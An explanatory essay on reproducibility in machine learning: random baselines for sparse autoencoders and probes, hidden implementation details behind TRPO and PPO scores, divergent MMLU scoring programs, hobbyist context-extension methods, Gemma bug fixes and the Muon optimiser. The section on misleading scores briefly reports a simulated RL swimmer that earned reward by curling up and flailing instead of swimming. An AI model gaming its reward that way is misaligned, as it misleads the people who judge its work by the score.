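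Heap and colleagues found that a simple measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate trained models from random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but kept responding to only one or a few in random models. Earlier work had also used description scores to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models, so this test had become less informative as researchers moved to bigger models.

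Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline, the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild an activation stay at their random starting values. In another, the weights that detect features do. A third lets the rebuilding directions move, provided that they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. For Gemma 2 2B, the comparison with normal SAEs was as follows:

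| Test | Baseline | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third test comes from SAEBench, a public suite for comparing SAEs. Researchers had taken good results on such tests as evidence that an SAE had found real features. The baselines nearly matched those results, even though they had much less freedom to learn.

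The third baseline is only partly random, however, because its directions still have quite a lot of room to learn. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Korznikov and colleagues found further evidence against relying on these scores when they tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. But TopK features depended more on the seed in Paulo and Belrose's study, so an SAE chosen for its results on one test may do worse on another.

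SAEBench is still useful because a low score can reveal a bad SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used it to check that their more stable SAE hadn't become worse in other ways. High scores, however, need to be compared with those of a random baseline.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers so many spots that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

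*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of reckoning that followed in neuroscience. Its proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The researcher applies the same method to versions of the model that lack the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights, and sees how often they score as well as the real one. With B such copies,

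p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 copies reaches the real model's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes. In BERT, a probe on any layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. In Pythia 160M, a probe could use a place's name to estimate its location, explaining about 45% of the variation in coordinates before the model had done any processing. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, with a clear difference only in the later layers.

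BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar despite these results, because much of it is already in the embeddings and passes through even random layers. Comparing the model with random copies measures only what the trained layers add, whereas comparing it with guessing also counts what was already in the embeddings.

According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence, and a significance test doesn't solve this. Its example is a model with two components, A and B, that each copy the same input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone reproduces every output when B is set to zero, and B does the same when A is set to zero. More data won't help to choose between these two circuits, and neither will preferring the smaller one, because they are the same size.

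A different experiment does help. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1 but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules that circuit out. The reverse test rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both components passes. In Murano, replacing the output of the three "Mary" heads with an average barely changed GPT-2's answer, perhaps for a similar reason, since other heads may be able to do the same job. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

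In response to the possible objection that interpretability simply needs better methods, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical corrections that people introduced one at a time. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, which careful work can discover, would still need evidence that singles it out. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses. This exception is sensible and covers much of what people do on Neuronpedia, but someone writing up a hypothesis from browsing features can easily present it as a finding.

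Random weights are also an easy standard to beat for many circuits, because a random model can't do the task. A partly trained copy, or one with only a few layers randomised, would be a harder test. The paper suggests both and recommends that researchers report which alternative they used, since each tests something different.

### Do easy tools produce more false findings?

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability findings are false, or compared the numbers from before and after TransformerLens. The evidence on whether shared tools have made false findings more or less common is therefore indirect.

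Convenient tools could make it easier to mistake chance results for findings. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, about seven will pass by chance even if none of them matters. A library can run those tests in a few lines of code and rank the heads by effect, and one will rank first whether or not it matters. Interpretability is unusually prone to this problem because a researcher can try many layers, positions and prompts in an afternoon, AI agents can try far more, and a paper may mention only the combination that worked.

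But the people who exposed these problems also relied on shared tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an open-source library, which took about 12 hours per SAE on one graphics card, and scored them with public tests. Heap and colleagues adapted other groups' published code for training and evaluation. Gerasimov and colleagues could hardly have trained 96 SAEs if each had taken as much effort as the earliest SAEs did. Pythia's developers published the weights from before training began, so anyone studying a Pythia model can get an untrained copy by loading a different checkpoint.

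The tools have probably increased false findings more than they have increased the means of catching them. The critical studies mostly test methods in general and seldom recheck a particular published claim. A researcher can get a finding by calling one function, but usually has to write the comparison that tests whether it beats chance. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several useful comparisons, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations, need at most one run of the model. A library that ran one of these by default and printed the result next to the real score would show the check to people who hadn't thought to ask for it.

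## How other areas of machine learning compare

Reinforcement learning researchers found in 2017 that switching codebases could change a method's score severalfold. People who test, extend and train language models have since had similar problems. But most of these areas have a numerical measure of success that nearly everyone accepts, which interpretability largely lacks. This may be why companies have used several amateur ideas from these areas in their models, while academic papers have made little use of hobbyists' steering tools.

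### One training method in three codebases

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Researchers often compare methods by the total reward they earn controlling simulated robots, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran TRPO, a popular training method, from three public codebases with the same settings. These were the average rewards over five runs:

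| Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO did best on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. Someone with a new method could easily beat TRPO by comparing the method with a weaker version, perhaps without knowing that a better one existed.

Random seeds also affected results. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. Although both groups used the same method, their average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some give larger differences than others, so the result shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper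 that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 as a refinement of TRPO. Both methods try to keep each update small, so that the program doesn't wreck what it has already learned. TRPO limits how far the program's choices may shift on average. PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping, which looks at the ratio

ρ = (new probability of an action) / (old probability of that action).

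When an action turns out well, PPO's objective typically stops increasing once the action's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. For an action with a probability of 10%, going beyond 12% in one update doesn't improve the objective. PPO scored better than TRPO, and people generally attributed the improvement to this limit, called clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper left out or barely described. The code rescaled rewards, for instance, and sometimes lowered the learning rate as training went on. They tested both methods with and without such changes, training at least 80 agents for each average:

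| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Without the changes, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d and only somewhat better on the other two robots. Adding the changes to TRPO closed about half of its gap with full PPO on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper. On Humanoid, TRPO overtook PPO. Extra tuning may have helped there, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO.

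PPO with the other code changes but no clipping beat PPO with clipping alone on all three robots. Clipping also failed to keep the ratios within the limit in practice. PPO did earn higher reward, but researchers had explained it wrongly, and nothing in the score indicated the mistake.

### Two kinds of reference code

OpenAI's PPO code also changed over time. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists scores for successive versions on the video game Breakout. The original PPO paper reported 275, OpenAI's documentation gave 114 for a 2018 revision, and the post's own runs of the last version reached 409. Different people ran these tests, so the code may not explain all of the differences in score.

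One of the post's 37 details is a constant of 0.00001 that prevents division by zero in the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. The PPO paper didn't mention this constant, and OpenAI's code had no setting for it.

Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library that grew out of OpenAI's code, offers tested versions of seven methods. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2021) report that automatic tests cover 95% of its code. The maintainers also compared the library's learning curves with those of the original implementations. In their release announcement, they show two runs of one method that learned very differently, although the only difference in code, hardware or settings was the optimiser's constant, which was 0.00001 in one and 0.0000001 in the other. Testing each function on its own wouldn't have caught this, since both values are valid.

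CleanRL makes the details of each method easier to see by putting the method in a single file. *CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) matched Stable-Baselines3 on Breakout with 337 lines of code. In a typical modular library, a reader has to follow PPO through 7 to 15 files. CleanRL's version of PPO for Atari games differs from its basic version by about 30 lines. The drawback is duplication, since a fix in one file may need repeating in several others. Huang and colleagues also published thousands of training runs with their code, settings and videos.

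TransformerLens resembles Stable-Baselines3, and its GPT-2-only teaching notebook is closer to CleanRL. But the TransformerLens developers have no equivalent of a published learning curve to check against. They can check that the library's logits match Hugging Face's, but this tests whether the model runs correctly, not whether an experiment on it measures what the researcher thinks it does.

### Old mistakes in training language models

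Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on maths problems whose answers a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that this work is repeating the earlier crisis, with people reporting their best score during training or the result from a single seed. Its own example is a peak score of 66.7% that a fairer evaluation did not reproduce.

Method names are ambiguous here too. Many projects use GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that three popular training libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, have different defaults for GRPO, and that TRL alone includes several incompatible variants. Writing "we trained with GRPO" therefore leaves out about as much detail as writing "we used TransformerLens".

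One of these choices is whether to divide each answer's training signal by its length. If the library does this, a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction per token. *Rollout Cards* credits a fix for this with gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. The gains were measured against two models from other projects, so other differences may have contributed. The competition has only 30 problems, so 7.3 points is about two problems.

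Some software faults don't show up in training metrics. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can penalize a model for moving too far from a reference copy. The open-source library TRL calculated this penalty's gradient incorrectly when users chose to weight whole answers instead of single tokens. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the training loss still fell and the rewards still rose as expected. A contributor found the fault by cross-checking the code, and nobody knows how many training runs it affected.

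Users rarely report training failures in public. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) searched the issues and discussions of seven training frameworks and found 48 such reports among 7,075 threads opened since January 2025.

### One exam, three scores

In 2023, Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard that scored open language models on four tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper, and one of them reported the discrepancy on the leaderboard's discussion page in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*.

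The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, an open-source library by the non-profit research group EleutherAI for running many tests on a model. Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. Hugging Face staff ran both programs and a third, Stanford's HELM, on the same models and questions for *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
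|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The harness scored Falcon 40B higher than LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs scored LLaMA much higher than Falcon. It also gave GPT-NeoX 33%, while the others gave it a score close to random guessing.

The prompts differed slightly. For instance, the harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in how they decided what the model had answered.

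Suppose the right answer is A, and a model gives "A" a probability of 30%, the other three letters 10% each, and some irrelevant word 40%. The original code compares only the four letters, so it marks the answer correct. HELM takes the model's most likely next word, which is the irrelevant one, and marks the answer wrong.

The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter and the text after it. Suppose a model gives the correct letter, A, a probability of 0.3 and gives C a probability of 0.1. If the text following A has a probability of 0.001, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003. If the text following C is more predictable, with a probability of 0.01, that answer's total is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. C has the higher total, and the model loses the point because the right answer had less predictable wording.

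None of these methods is obviously wrong. The original code helps weak models by ruling out irrelevant words, and HELM also tests whether the model follows the format. But the results aren't comparable, even though all three are called MMLU. A contributor called ollmer and others soon changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

Shared code didn't end the problem, because companies could still report results from their own code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who got 65.2% for a Gemini model that Google had reported at 71.8%. Many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to find the cause of such differences.

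By 2026, scoring had become harder in one respect, because models usually wrote out their reasoning and a program had to find the answer in the text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained models often put their final answer in a formatted maths box, while the originals tended to write something like "The correct answer is B". A program that reads only the box gives the original model no credit for that sentence.

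Lyu scored the same outputs with programs copied from public repositories and with a new program that accepts either answer format. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, training appeared to raise scores on general multiple-choice tests by an average of 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the new one, so 82% of the apparent improvement came from the format. The gain for the same outputs typically varied by about 15 points between public programs.

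These figures don't show that published results are wrong by the same amount. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests that the programs' own repositories don't use them for. In a pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Anyone who has saved a model's outputs can check their results by scoring the outputs again with a second program on an ordinary computer.

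### Stretching a model's context

In early 2023, the open LLaMA models could handle only about 2,000 tokens at once, and hobbyists wanted more for long stories and conversations. These models mark positions by rotating pairs of numbers, so position 8,000 involves angles that don't occur in training on sequences of 2,000 tokens.

A hobbyist called kaiokendev proposed extending a language model's context by squeezing the token positions together. To stretch the context by a factor of four, the program divides every position by four, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000. With a little further training, the model learns to handle fractional positions like 1.25. Chen and colleagues published the same idea at about the same time.

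Squeezing makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, however. The fastest pair of numbers normally turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and after squeezing it turns by only a quarter of that. In a Reddit post, a user called bloc97 suggested slowing the pairs by different amounts. In LLaMA, pair j turns by

b^(−2j/128) radians per token,

where j runs from 0 to 63 and b is 10,000. To stretch the context by a factor s, bloc97 replaced b with

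b′ = b × s^(128/126).

For s = 4, b′ is about 40,900. The fastest pair (j = 0) still turns by 1 radian, because b′⁰ = 1, while the slowest turns at exactly a quarter of its original speed. The other pairs slow down by factors between 1 and 4. The change takes one line of code and worked fairly well without further training.

bloc97 later refined this by leaving alone the pairs that turn many times within the original context. Another Reddit user, emozilla, suggested stretching only as far as the current text requires, so that short texts don't suffer.

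*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes these posts and combines some of their ideas into a new method. The paper credits kaiokendev, bloc97 and emozilla by username, and it lists bloc and emozilla as the contact names for Peng and Quesnelle, so two of the hobbyists were evidently publishing their own work. By then, Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's method. Peng and colleagues say Meta's Code Llama used bloc97's, though Meta gave its version another name and simply raised b to 1 million.

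Peng and colleagues could test the method with measures that other people already used. One was perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On ten long documents, the perplexity of a Llama 2 model with its context window extended to 32 times the original length kept falling as the model saw more text, from 3.56 at 8,000 tokens to 2.37 at 131,000. A model extended only 16 times had a perplexity above 10 at 131,000 tokens, a clear failure. In another test, the model had to find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text.

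They also ran the tests from Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that extending the context lowered scores on MMLU. When LLaMA 7B's context was extended by a factor of 16, its MMLU score fell from 35.7% to 25.9% with plain squeezing, about the level of guessing, to 30.0% with YaRN, and to 32.7% with bloc97's refined method. YaRN was better on two of the other three tests, so readers could choose based on their needs.

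### Eight faults in Gemma

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024. Two weeks later, the brothers Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the training library Unsloth, published a list of eight bugs in Gemma. They had no revenue or funding. According to Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), they started looking because the training losses didn't match up.

Some of the problems came from rounding. The Keras version of Gemma stored token positions in a 16-bit format that can't represent large whole numbers exactly, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192 and the model couldn't distinguish them. Hugging Face's version had a similar fault. Two other items, a typo in Google's report and advice to include the beginning-of-sequence token, weren't bugs in the code.

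The Hans could compare each version with Google DeepMind's own code and see whether the difference shrank. They sent one fix to Hugging Face, which released it in Transformers 4.38.2, and another to the PyTorch version of Gemma. Maintainers could check that the numbers now matched without having to know or trust the Hans.

### An optimiser from a speed contest

In 2024, the machine learning researcher Keller Jordan started a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Every entry has to reach the same prediction error, and entrants publish their code so others can rerun it and build on it. Within two years, the record fell from 45 minutes to just over 2 minutes.

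One of the improvements was a new optimiser called Muon. An ordinary update may change a weight matrix a hundred times more in one direction than in another. Muon keeps the update's strength between about 0.7 and 1.3 in every direction, so the model also learns from directions with weak signals. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, report that it sped up training to the level of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record for a standard image recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds.

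Success on a small model might not have carried over to large ones. A contest can't test this, so companies had to try Muon on large models themselves. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models, were trained with Muon, and NVIDIA's training software now supports it.

The size of Muon's benefit is less certain. The blog series *AdamW or Muon?* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the standard optimiser. Part II describes an independent test on a model with 4.7 billion parameters, in which Muon reached a loss of 2.237 and AdamW 2.243. Small differences in loss can take a lot of extra training to close, so these results may conflict less than they seem to.

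### How interpretability compares

| Area | Agreed score | How soon a fault shows | Who tests | How an outsider's result gains acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, though it depends on code and seed | Within one run if the reward drops, otherwise perhaps never | Library maintainers and researchers who need a baseline | It matches or beats published results, and a library adds it |
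| Language-model evaluation | The exams are common, but the scoring isn't | Quickly, if a famous model's score looks wrong | Leaderboard users and developers of test software | Maintainers merge the correction and rerun the tests |
| Running and extending open models | Perplexity, retrieval tests, agreement with the original code | Often within minutes | Anyone who can run the model | People try it, then a library or company adopts it |
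| Training methods | Time or computation needed to reach a set loss | Within one short run | Contest entrants, then companies | It sets a record, then works on larger models |
| Interpretability and steering | None for most findings; matching logits for library code | Sometimes after months, sometimes never | Mostly users and a few maintainers | People start using it, and a paper may test it later |

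One explanation for these differences is that a shared score lets strangers show that their work is an improvement. bloc97 could post a formula on Reddit, and any reader with a suitable graphics card could check whether it lowered perplexity. But when a hobbyist built a wrapper that rescales activations after steering, nobody could say whether the stories had improved. A claim that an SAE feature stands for California is even harder to settle, because readers have to decide for themselves what would make it wrong.

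### Scores that mislead

A model can score well on a shared metric without doing the intended task. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looked like progress, and only a video showed that it wasn't swimming.

People can also exploit a score deliberately. LMArena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two replies they prefer. In 2025, Meta customised a version of Llama 4 to appeal to these visitors and entered it instead of the model it released. LMArena later changed its rules, according to a statement in Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks*.

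Even honest scores become less useful over time. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard after a year. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the tests, and that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the questions.

These failures weaken the explanation but don't refute it. Outsiders discovered several of them because the scores were public. LLaMA's low MMLU result attracted attention because Meta had published a higher one for the same benchmark. An interpretability researcher who gets an unexpected result from a new model usually has no published score to compare it with.

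### Questions that a score can't answer

PPO is a more serious counterexample. Reinforcement learning researchers had an agreed score, yet for about three years they credited PPO's success mainly to clipping. The score showed that PPO worked better than TRPO but not why, so Engstrom and colleagues had to switch parts of the method on and off to find out.

Most interpretability claims are about why a model does something, so they resemble the question about clipping more than the question of which method earns more reward. Interpretability researchers also test their explanations by removing components, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning researchers have an easier job because a training method has fairly few parts, which people wrote and can name, while a language model has billions of weights nobody designed.

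Some interpretability tasks have known answers, such as those that use tiny transformers with known programs or artificial activations with known features. An outsider could use these tasks to show that a method finds the right answer more often than its rivals. But they test only the kinds of structure their designers thought to include, so success on them is weaker evidence that a method works on a real model than lower perplexity is that a context extension method works.

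Steering comes closer to having a score, since researchers can measure whether a model's replies change as intended and how much accuracy it loses on other tasks. But many hobbyists wanted better fiction, which has no agreed score, and they wouldn't have learned much from a benchmark that checks whether a reply mentions some concept.

### Cost and demand

A good score doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Pan looked at 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. Only 37 of the methods (2.3%) made it into any of the seven training frameworks. The number of papers grew from 72 in the first of five quarterly groups to 386 in the last, but frameworks added just five to seven methods from each group within 180 days.

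Maintainers seldom rejected these methods in public. For 96% of the methods that no framework added, nobody had cited the paper in any of the frameworks' public threads. Frameworks could add successful methods very quickly, with a median delay of about 30 days. For recent methods that at least three frameworks added, named people outside the author list made 40 of the 70 additions, and the authors made six.

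Pan compared methods from 2025 that got in with a sample of those that didn't:

| Feature of the paper | Added to a framework | Not added |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed only a number, limit, mask or weight in the existing formula | 29% | 9% |
| Released its code | 44% | 44% |

These are only associations, since groups that can afford large experiments may also be better known or have better ideas. But the large-model gap remained when Pan left out papers from the companies that maintain the frameworks. This suggests that a score helps outsiders much less when a convincing test is very expensive. By contrast, bloc97 needed only a model that people already had at home, and an attempt at the speed record takes minutes on rented hardware.

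Demand probably also matters. Companies wanted longer contexts and cheaper training, and could use YaRN or Muon as soon as they had checked that it worked. Fewer people need a better way to find circuits in GPT-2, and a company that adopts one doesn't immediately save money or gain customers.

The logit lens spread without a score or obvious commercial demand, probably because anyone could try it in a free notebook. But people couldn't tell from trying it how far to trust what they saw.
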